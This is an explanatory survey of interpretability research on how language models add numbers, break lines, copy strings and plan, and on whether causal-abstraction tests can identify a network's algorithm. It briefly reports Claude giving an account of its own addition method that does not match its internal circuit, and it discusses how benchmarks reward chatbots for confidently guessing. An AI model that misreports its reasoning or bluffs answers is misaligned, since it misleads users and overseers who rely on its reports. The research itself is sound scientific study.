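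To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix version of the right number's activation. At the most effective layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Copying in the full activation from the correct prompt raised it by 8.34, and a general-purpose summary that also used nine quantities, but no helix, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no comparable effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

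They also traced the helices through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the final token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into scores for possible answers. This process resembles the "clock" method from modular addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the MLPs use the rules for adding angles, but they have direct evidence only for the step's inputs and outputs. The helix for the sum also explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B than of the other models, and they accept that the clock method may be one of several that a model uses together.

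### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used the feature-tracing method from their rhyming study to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. In this path, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

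Lindsey and colleagues call features such as "6 plus 9" lookup-table features, because the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do. Unlike people adding on paper, though, Haiku doesn't need to carry the 1 from 15 into the next column, because it also estimates the size of the sum.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They suggest that the model learned to reply like this from explanations in its training text, but that training shaped its addition circuit in a different way.

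The "6 plus 9" feature was also active on text without a written sum. One example was a list of citations that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes had started at minute 6 and would end at minute 45.

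Haiku can also use the result of an addition without writing it. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Other features, which are active when there is more to calculate, let it use 9 as a step towards 27 instead.

### Whether the accounts of addition conflict

The accounts of addition have more in common than their titles suggest. A unit that reads a wave from a helix can look exactly like a unit that follows a heuristic. For example, a wave that repeats every 10 and peaks when the sum ends in 5 has a value of 1 for those sums and at most 0.81 for any others. A unit that subtracts 0.9 from this value and is active only when the result is positive responds only to sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify that as a last-digit rule, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as a wave with a period of 10. Similarly, a slowly changing wave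 can produce a range rule.

The heuristic account also doesn't explain how the network compares the two numbers in 226 − 68, which some part of it must do before a rule such as "the answer lies between 150 and 180" can apply. The helix might explain this, because its straight part represents the size of each number, and a unit can subtract one size from the other. Haiku's two paths look like rough and precise versions of the same approach. But Anthropic researchers also found features in Haiku for numbers that begin with particular digits, and a few repeating waves can't describe those features well.

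The accounts disagree about how unified the process is. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the network builds a single representation of the sum, which later layers read. Nikankin and colleagues think many separate rules each make the correct answer more likely. A model could do both, with the rules reading from a partial representation of the sum.

Researchers could test this by removing only the circle that repeats every 10 from a model's activations for both numbers. If the last-digit rules depend on the helix, those rules should fail while the range rules still work, and the wrong answers should be about the right size but end in the wrong digit. Even a clear result might apply only to some models, because the models in both studies treat a number such as 226 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that split numbers into digits may work differently.

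### Counting characters in a line

Arithmetic is only a small part of most training text, but many documents, including source code, old emails and court rulings, have lines broken at a fixed width. To predict where a line will end, a model has to estimate how many characters the line already contains, how many will fit, and whether the next word is too long. People can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths.

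In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. As Scott Alexander points out in his Astral Codex Ten post, a line break is a token, so breaking lines is a next-token prediction task.

The researchers removed the line breaks from a range of prose texts and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly. In their main example, the limit was 50 characters and the current line had reached 42. The next word was "aluminum", which needed ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight were left, so the model predicted a line break.

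The vector for each token contains information about the token's length. Attention heads in the first layer use this information to estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Roughly speaking, a head counts about four characters for each token, then corrects the total if recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Different heads cover different stretches of the line. Together, five first-layer heads give a fairly good estimate, which heads in the second layer improve. The result is still approximate, and probes on the resulting activations were typically off by about five characters.

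When Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisted curve that lay almost entirely within six dimensions. Mathematicians call a smooth shape like this a manifold. Neighbouring counts are close together on the curve, but it bends enough to keep more distant counts apart. This representation falls between using a single direction, which would need about 150 distinguishable levels on one line, and using a separate direction for every count, which would take up 150 dimensions.

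### Comparing the count with the line width

The model represents the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, at the line-break tokens. An attention head then compares this width with the current line's character count by rotating one curve relative to the other. In a simplified version with a single circle, where each character is 2 degrees, a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. If the head adds 16 degrees to the count's angle, the two angles match when eight characters are left. In a document with lines of 80, the same head would produce a match at 72 characters, so the model doesn't need a separate rule for each width.

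When the match is good, the head attends strongly to the previous line break, which signals that the end of the line is near. A single head would give similar signals whether 5 or 17 characters were left, so the model uses several heads with different rotations. Their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter.

Later layers combine the space remaining on the line with the length of the predicted next word. One feature becomes active only when that word is too long to fit, and it raises the probability of a line break. As with the planned rhymes, the model represents a word before writing it. It represents the remaining space and the word's length along nearly perpendicular directions, so one flat boundary can separate most cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't.

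Several interventions support this account. Removing the dimensions that hold the character count greatly increased the loss where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with average activations for other counts. Doing this in only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model broke the line. They could also control the prediction by changing the model's representation of the space remaining.

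They then used their account to find a way to mislead the model. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks sections in a common format for listing code changes, where it can make sense to start counting after the symbols. When the researchers put "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly associated with code. So the comparison of count and width is general, but it depends on learned cues about where to start counting, and those cues can be wrong.

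Gurnee and colleagues also did not work out how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of line width, or how it handles words made of several tokens. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on models with public parameters, also found features that respond most strongly at particular positions in a line, but larger models were not always better at predicting line breaks.

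### Lookup as one step in an algorithm

Haiku retrieves the last digit of 6 + 9 when adding and the approximate length of each token when breaking lines, but neither is its answer. To find the sum, it must combine the digit with an estimate of the sum's size. To decide where to break the line, it must add up the token lengths and compare the total with the line's width.

As in modular addition, these small tables take far less storage than a table of answers. A table of answers for sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, while a table of last digits has 100. Most methods that people would call algorithms also include some lookup. For example, a child who adds long numbers in columns has to remember that 6 + 9 is 15.

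Finding a memorised item inside a model doesn't by itself show that the model answers by lookup. It also matters what the model does with the item and how many different inputs it uses the item for. The "6 plus 9" feature contributes to written sums, publication dates and the times of astronomical observations, whereas a store of complete answers would need separate entries for these.

The reliability of such a method depends on the other steps as well as the table. In the simplified account of Haiku's addition, the estimate of the sum's size has to be within 5 of the right answer. An estimate of 92 gives the correct sum, 95, because that is the nearest number ending in 5. An estimate of 89 would give 85, so the model would be wrong by ten even though it had retrieved the correct last digit.

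## What does the next-token objective still explain about trained models?

Someone who knows only how a language model was trained can predict some of its mistakes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, made several such predictions and tested them on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction, and the "embers" are the traces this training leaves in a model's behavior when people use it for other tasks.

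McCoy and colleagues reason about a language model from the problem it was trained to solve, a method that comes from biology and cognitive science. Clark's nutcracker, for example, is a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, so one would expect it to have a good memory for places. It does better on spatial memory tests than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on stored seeds.

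### Likely and unlikely answers

Suppose a model has to find the best output for a given input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. In a task with only one right answer, such as decoding a cipher, the first factor is zero for every wrong output, so the second shouldn't matter. But a trained network only approximates the first factor, so it gives some probability to near misses, and common near misses then have an advantage over rare correct answers.

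The main test used rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. One encoded sentence was "Well, if they don't code, so be it", which the researchers made by changing one letter of "come". If a network scored "code" as fitting the cipher nine times as well as "come", but scored "come" as 50 times as likely in that sentence, it would give "come" odds of 50 to 9, or a probability of about 85%. If it scored "code" as fitting 999 times as well, the probability of "come" would drop to about 5%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model will behave somewhat as if it calculated these two factors, not that it does calculate them.

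McCoy and colleagues prepared 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, a second set with some words replaced by unlikely ones, and a third with the words of the second set shuffled. When the sentences were encoded with a shift cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary ones correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was a shuffled one. On encoded sentences where an unlikely word replaced a similar, more natural one, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more natural sentence more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own". With a less familiar cipher that shifts letters by ten places, it once replied with the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

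The researchers also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with letters shifted by one and 76% with letters shifted by three, but only 2% with letters shifted by two. A person who could decode shifts of one and three would be unlikely to fail at a shift of two. Shifts of one and three are common in web text, the latter partly because Julius Caesar used it. GPT-4 also put words in alphabetical order much more reliably than in reverse order (80% against 32%), and web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often. In a control comparison, GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, which web text mentions about equally often.

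Although the models receive tokens rather than letters, GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words, which suggests that it had information about their letters.

Ku and colleagues use these results as an example of what an analysis at Marr's computational level can achieve. The predictions are impressive, but they follow from the objective only if the network learned the task imperfectly. A network that reached the lowest possible loss on correctly decoded messages would decode unlikely sentences as well as likely ones. The predictions also depend on how often each task appears in the training text, which is hard for outsiders to measure. In the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined, 13 was by far the most common shift, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents.

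The results also show little about the steps GPT-4 uses. A network that shifted letters unreliably and one that recalled fragments of coded text could both default to likely words when uncertain of the correct ones.

### Reasoning models

GPT-4 is now an old model, and in most of these tests it had to answer straight away. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it trained with reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave this preview some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

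Most of the difference between common and rare tasks disappeared in o1. GPT-4 correctly formed words from the second letters of a list of words 3% of the time, while o1 did so 99.9% of the time. But o1 still decoded 92% of the most likely sentences in the cipher test and only 47% of the least likely. It also tended to use more tokens in its hidden reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

Scores near 100% can hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When they gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", it sorted them better in alphabetical than in reverse order. It decoded shift ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 equally well when the sentences were likely, but did worse with 12 when the sentences were unlikely. On acronyms, its accuracy was almost identical for the common and rare versions, but it used far more tokens on the rare version.

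McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model might favour likely text as it writes its reasoning, or might favour lines of reasoning that end in a plausible-looking answer. They also point out that running a program to shift the letters would avoid the problem, because the program applies the same shift whether or not the result is a likely sentence.

A model trained on two objectives should show signs of both, so these results fit the original argument. They also make it harder to refute, because one can attribute a rise in accuracy on unlikely answers to the newer training and the absence of a rise to the older. A firm prediction would require knowing how much each kind of training contributes, and the description of the objectives doesn't include that.

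*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found a similar difference in OpenAI's GPT-4o. With a shift of 12, the model got at most 36% of answers exactly right on natural text and 20% on random text. Both o1 and GPT-4o are well behind today's strongest models, so we can't tell from these figures whether the effect persists. Testing newer models will probably require harder examples, which McCoy and colleagues already needed for o1.

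### Copying a string

More recent models still make mistakes in copying, another task with only one right answer. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) attributes these errors partly to the objective. Training minimises the average loss per token, but a model with a low average loss can still make errors in most long copies, because small error rates compound. The paper also points to tokenizers that split numbers into pieces and to post-training that rewards concise answers.

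Accuracy depends on a string's pattern as well as its length, so compounding can't be the whole explanation. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings of two symbols, up to about 4,000 symbols long, and on lists of numbers to be formatted for Python. All three models failed on a substantial share of the strings. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, and also when the researchers kept the length at 1,000 symbols and made the string more repetitive.

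Wen and colleagues think the models mix two methods of copying. One method keeps track of the position and retrieves the symbol at the same position in the original. The other matches the last few symbols written and copies whatever followed them in the original, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. The second method has trouble with repetition. In "011001100111", for instance, "011" occurs three times, followed twice by 0 and once by 1. The researchers found signs of both methods in the attention patterns of a small transformer they trained to copy, but they didn't inspect the large models in this way.

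They then changed how the network represents position. A standard transformer represents how far apart two tokens are, but in copying, the distance from each symbol to its original depends on the string's length. The researchers instead gave each token a row and a column, starting a new row at every line break, so that a symbol and its copy shared a column. A one-layer network of this kind, trained only on strings of up to 100 symbols, copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times that length. Networks with standard position encodings also learned by predicting the next token, but they failed on strings much longer than those they were trained on.

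A 1.4-billion-parameter language model trained with the new encoding, and then trained further on copying, was nearly perfect on one of the main tests. Qwen3-8B, a larger model with a standard encoding, still failed after the same further training. So the next-token objective can explain why a small error rate is tolerable during training, but the pattern of errors depends heavily on the architecture.

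An explanation like McCoy and colleagues' might account for some of these mistakes. In a nearly regular string, an irregular symbol is an unlikely continuation, and a model might "correct" it as GPT-4 corrected "owl". The experiment didn't test this, but one could check whether the errors mostly replace irregular symbols with regular ones or mostly come from losing track of the position in the string.

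### Learning to follow a path without planning it

The failing models described so far were trained on general text and might have seen too few examples of the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task that networks fail even after training on 200,000 examples of it.

The network receives a map of numbered points. Several separate paths lead outward from a starting point, and one of them ends at the goal. A small example, with two paths, could look like this:

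7 → 12 → 31 → 50

7 → 45 → 3 → 88

The network's input contains only the individual links, in random order, along with the start, 7, and the goal, 88. The network has to output 7, 45, 3, 88. Working forward from 7, it can't determine whether 12 or 45 is right without following both paths. Working backward is easy, because only 3 leads to 88, only 45 leads to 3, and only 7 leads to 45.

During training, the network predicts each number given the correct earlier numbers. To predict 3 after 7, 45, it only has to find the link that starts at 45. To predict 88, it finds the link that starts at 3. Neither step requires it to use the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues.

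Only the first choice, between 12 and 45, still requires the network to find the whole path. But the network has already learned to predict the other numbers with the cheat, so their loss no longer trains it to trace the path backward. It would have to learn the entire search from whether its first choice was right, and a search with one wrong step does no better than guessing. If there were ten possible operations for each of four steps, only one of the 10,000 combinations might work, and the results of the others would not show which was closer to correct.

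In the experiments, networks fitted all the training examples but chose among the paths at random on new maps. With five paths, they were right about a fifth of the time. The new maps had the same shape as the training maps, so longer or unusual tests didn't cause the failure. To check for the cheat, the researchers supplied a random first step and let the networks continue. Nearly all of them followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

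The same thing happened in transformers and in Mamba, a network of a different design, and a transformer that had already learned from ordinary text failed too. Two changes to training helped:

- The researchers replaced the true earlier numbers with a meaningless placeholder, so the network had to predict the whole path from the map. This was often too hard for the networks to learn at all, but on some of the easier maps they learned it and solved new ones. They became accurate on the later points of the path first, as one would expect if they were working backward.
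- They kept ordinary next-token training but reversed the answers, so the network had to output 88, 3, 45, 7. Even networks trained from scratch could then learn the task, since every number follows from the one before it.

The second result shows that the architecture can represent the solution and that next-token training can find it when the answer is in a convenient order. The failure therefore comes from the objective combined with the order of the data and the way gradient descent learns, not from the objective's minimum. A network that solved every map would have a lower loss on new maps, but training doesn't reach that solution.

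This is compatible with the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. A rough guess at a rhyme can already improve the prediction of several words in the line, so training can reward a partial version of the skill. In the path task, a partial search doesn't improve prediction at all. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with stories, where an author may have to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it. Their result shows that next-token training can prevent a network from learning to look ahead, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

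### Tasks with many right answers

In some tasks, no ordering of the answer's tokens is convenient for next-token prediction. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies such tasks using toy versions of creative work.

One of the toy tasks resembles a pun. "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers" connects two unrelated things, shoes and spies, through a word that suits both. The writer has to think of "sneakers" before writing the question, although it comes last. In the task, each "parent" in a network of symbols has several "children", and the model must write two children followed by the parent they share. The prompt doesn't list the connections, so the model has to remember them from examples it saw in training.

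To score a model, the researchers generate many answers and calculate

creativity = (number of different answers that are valid and absent from the training data) / (number of answers generated)

Suppose a model generates 100 answers, of which 80 are valid. If 50 of the valid answers are absent from the training data, but 10 of those are repeats, 40 distinct new answers remain and the score is 0.4. A model that only reproduced its training examples would score zero.

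Nagarajan and colleagues trained Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma model on four such tasks, using either ordinary next-token training or the placeholder method from the path-finding study. With the placeholder method, the model scored higher on creativity in all four tasks and copied fewer of its training examples. Diffusion models, which don't write from left to right, also did better than models trained with the ordinary next-token method.

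Putting the parent first would make the pun-like task easier. But another task asks for triangles, sets of three symbols that are all connected to one another. Whichever symbol comes first, the model has to choose it with the other two in mind, so changing the order, which worked for path-finding, doesn't help here.

The effect is weaker here than in the path task, and Nagarajan and colleagues describe next-token training as inefficient with data, not unable to learn these tasks. Still, the comparison on Gemma is good evidence about the objective, because the starting model and the task were the same. It is unclear how far the result applies to real puns or research ideas, since the score measures only whether an answer is new and valid, not whether anyone would find it interesting.

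The way a program introduces randomness also matters. Normally, it picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The researchers instead put a random string before each training example and each prompt. The model then gave varied, original answers even when the program always chose the most probable token. They suspect the random string fixes one idea before the model starts writing, so the model doesn't have to spread its probabilities over many ideas at once.

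### Confident errors

The objective may also help explain why models confidently state falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical argument for this that starts with a base model and assumes almost nothing about its internals.

They compare writing true statements with the easier-looking task of recognising them. Imagine a mixture that is half true statements like those in the training text and half random plausible errors. One can use a language model to sort them by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. A model that rarely wrote errors would be good at this sorting. So if the sorting is hard, the model must write errors:

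share of errors written ≥ 2 × share of statements missorted − (number of true statements / number of errors) − δ

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text at that threshold. If a model misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays, each birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, and δ is 1%, then at least about 18.7% of what the model writes must be wrong.

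Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know a person's birthday only if the training text gave it. Kalai and colleagues use an old statistical result that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Minimizing the next-token loss tends to make a model's probabilities match the text, which keeps δ small. A model could avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict ordinary text badly, because people who mention a birthday usually state it. There is therefore a trade-off for base models between accurate probabilities and avoiding falsehoods.

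Post-training could teach chatbots to decline to answer instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots still guess because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is only 10% sure still does better by guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, such as 75%, and subtracting three points for an error. A guess at 75% confidence then has an expected score of 0.75 − 3 × 0.25, or zero, the same as declining.

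Wei Xing, writing in *The Conversation* in 2025, objected that this remedy would drive users away, because people want a chatbot that answers. This criticizes the proposal more than the mathematics, but it suggests that commercial incentives would keep models guessing even if the tests changed. The argument also gives only a minimum number of errors, without identifying them. Explaining why a model invents a birthday for one stranger but declines to give one for another would require studying what it has learned about its own uncertainty.

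The first half of the argument comes closest to an explanation from the objective alone. It applies to a lookup table as much as to a transformer, if their probabilities match the text equally well. But it also depends on a fact about the data, the share of birthdays that appear only once. The second half is about a different objective, because test scores aren't used to train a base model.

### Predicting a model from counts

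The most direct way to test a description based on training text is to count which tokens follow which in that text and check whether the counts reproduce the model's predictions. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. A simple n-gram rule takes the last few tokens of a prompt, finds every place they occur in the training text, and uses the share of times each token came next as that token's predicted probability.

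*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Timothy Nguyen, 2024) uses a broader family of rules, which can keep a token, drop it or accept any token in its place. For the prompt "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words. If the phrase occurs ten times and "slept" follows four times, this rule gives "slept" a probability of 40%. Another rule counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog". If that pattern occurs 500 times and "slept" follows 25 times, the probability is 5%. With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 rules.

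Nguyen trained transformers on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia, then looked for the rule that best matched each prediction. As he allowed more complex rules, the share of cases where the best rule and the transformer had the same top prediction rose to 79% on the stories and 68% on Wikipedia. The main model for the stories had only 160 million parameters.

These figures are high, but Nguyen selected each rule after seeing the prediction it had to match. With hundreds to choose from, one may match partly by luck. He calls the result a description and not an explanation because it can't be used to predict which rule will fit. A program that had to choose its rule without seeing the transformer's answer might do much worse.

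To find out where the rules work, Nguyen trained the same network five times on the same stories in different orders. The rules tended to fit well where the five networks agreed and badly where they didn't. The networks usually agreed on common contexts. This is what we would expect from the objective, because the loss pushes a network towards the actual next-token frequencies in contexts that occur often enough. But the rules also fitted many rare contexts on which the networks agreed. In those cases, the networks seemed to rely on part of the context, much as someone who has never read about a tired dog can still use what they have read about dogs.

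Nguyen suggests treating the disagreements as noise. Some probably are, but five networks could also disagree because they learned different general rules, which is why the bracket-sorting networks disagreed on strings their training hadn't covered. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations. They also leave out anything a model learns from the prompt, such as the meaning of a word the user has just invented.

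Early in training, the simplest rules fitted the network best, but more complex rules gradually came to fit it better. One would expect this if the network first learns the easiest ways to reduce the loss. It doesn't show that the network stores counts, because the bracket-depth counter matches the counts without storing any strings.

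## Can interpretability identify the algorithm a network uses?

Counts from the training text can match a network's predictions without showing how the network makes them, so claims about learned algorithms need evidence from inside the network. Most of that evidence comes from interventions that test hypotheses about parts of the network, such as replacing "spider" with "ant" in Claude's activations, but more than one algorithm can pass such a test.

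### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal version of the test. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and maps each variable onto a different part of the network, specifying which activations stand for which values. The researcher then runs the network on one input and patches one of those parts with its activations from a second input. This is called an interchange intervention. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm by giving the variable the value it would have on the second input. The score is

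interchange accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / (swaps tried)

If the two agree after every permitted swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

### Two algorithms that pass

Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has to output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This task is known as XOR. The first layer of the network keeps copies of a and b and computes n. The second layer computes f and s:

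n = max(0, a + b − 1)

f = max(0, a − n)

s = max(0, b − n)

The network outputs 1 if f + s is at least 1, and otherwise outputs 0.

| a | b | n | f | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One possible algorithm works by veto. It outputs 1 if "at least one input is 1" is true and "both inputs are 1" is false. We can map the first of these variables onto the copies of a and b, and the second onto n. Suppose we run the network on the inputs 1 and 1, but replace n with its value from a run on 1 and 0, which is 0. Under the algorithm, the output should be 1, because "at least one" is still true and "both" is now false. In the network, f and s both become 1, so the output is 1, as predicted.

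Another algorithm has the variables "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", and outputs 1 if either is true. These variables map onto f and s. If we run the network on 0 and 0 but take f from a run on 1 and 0, the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts.

Both algorithms agree with the network after every possible swap, including swaps of both variables at once, but only the first checks whether both inputs are 1. A reader can see from the formulas that the network computes n and then uses it to compute f and s, so each algorithm describes a different layer. A trained network doesn't come with such formulas, so a researcher who tested only one of the algorithms would get a perfect score and no hint that the other existed.

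### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted how many explanations fit a trained network. The network had learned XOR and was small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each.

The researchers tried two common strategies. The first is to find a part of the network that does the task by itself, called a circuit, and then interpret its units. They found 85 circuits, each with an average of about 536 consistent ways to read its units as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings between algorithm and network with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

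There are so many readings partly because activations aren't labelled true or false. A unit that adds two binary inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2. If we count values above 0.5 as true, the unit detects whether at least one input is 1, but if we count only values above 1.5, it detects whether both are.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models have far more units than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger in them.

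XOR is also an unusually weak test because, apart from added noise, it has only four possible inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. The researchers did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but the part they searched was again tiny.

### When the mapping does the work

In the XOR example, each variable corresponded to particular units. In larger networks, a feature is often spread over many units, so researchers use a learned function to translate the activations into new coordinates. They then swap one coordinate and translate the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there is no limit on how complicated this function can be, almost any algorithm can be mapped perfectly onto almost any network.

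For example, suppose a layer only copies a and b, and later layers compute their XOR, v. Someone claims that the copying layer already contains v. To test this, they translate the pair (a, b) into (v, b), which loses no information because v and b together determine a. They run the network on 0 and 0, which translates to v = 0 and b = 0, and replace v with the 1 from a run on 1 and 0. Translating back gives a = 1 and b = 0, so the later layers output 1, as they would if the claim were true. The same thing happens for every pair of runs, so the claim gets a perfect score even though the layer only copies its inputs, because the translation itself computes XOR.

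Davies and Khakzar describe an extreme case of the same problem with probes. Some systems caption images by training a language model to read the activations of a fixed image network. One could call the language model a very flexible probe, but its success wouldn't show that the image network can write captions.

The theorem by Sutter and colleagues has fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must keep enough information to tell all the inputs apart, and every output must be reachable from it. The network must also solve the task and have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

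Their experiments even used networks that couldn't solve the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two people is giving and outputs the other name. With a complicated mapping, this algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random parameters.

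The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists but not that anyone can find it. In another task, the researchers tested an algorithm that stores the first part of the input. Even with a complicated mapping, its score stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. They think the mapping was still too small.

### Stricter tests

One remedy is to allow only linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues used linear mappings that can only rotate or reflect the activations, so the mappings are much less able to carry out the algorithm themselves. On the sentence task, the most complicated mapping was nearly perfect at every stage of training, whereas the linear mapping improved roughly as the model learned the task, so the linear result seems more informative. But the researchers say they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings, which sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy and so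 may also have learned part of the task. A network might also represent some things in a way that no linear mapping can isolate, and Sutter and colleagues cite the number helix as part of the evidence for this.

Another remedy is to test the mapping on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complicated mapping failed. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general variable for who was giving.

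A proposed algorithm also implies that some changes to a network's activations should not affect its prediction. For example, a program that tracks the number and depth of brackets treats "()(" and "(()" as equivalent. If a network runs this program, swapping its activations after these two strings should leave its prediction unchanged. Barez and colleagues describe causal scrubbing, a method that makes such swaps systematically.

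Méloux and colleagues found that choosing by simplicity or sparsity did not narrow the explanations that pass to a single one. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and checking it against several independent criteria.

Engineers could also train networks that are easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues report that penalising nonzero parameters during training produces much smaller circuits, although this training is unstable and hard to scale.

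### Interpretable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into candidate features, have a similar problem. Researchers often judge these features by how easy they are to explain. In one common test, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages are tokens that activate the feature.

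*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this test on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. The random models can't predict text, yet in many cases their features scored about as well as those of the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. As a control, the researchers gave each token in the trained model a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

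The control suggests an explanation. A random network still starts with the same vector each time it receives the token "bridge", and its later layers can preserve that information. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for that token, and "the word bridge" is a good description of it. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract.

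These results show that a high average score doesn't prove that training produced the features. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that the features of trained models are meaningless. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, is hard to explain as a vector for one token, because it responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

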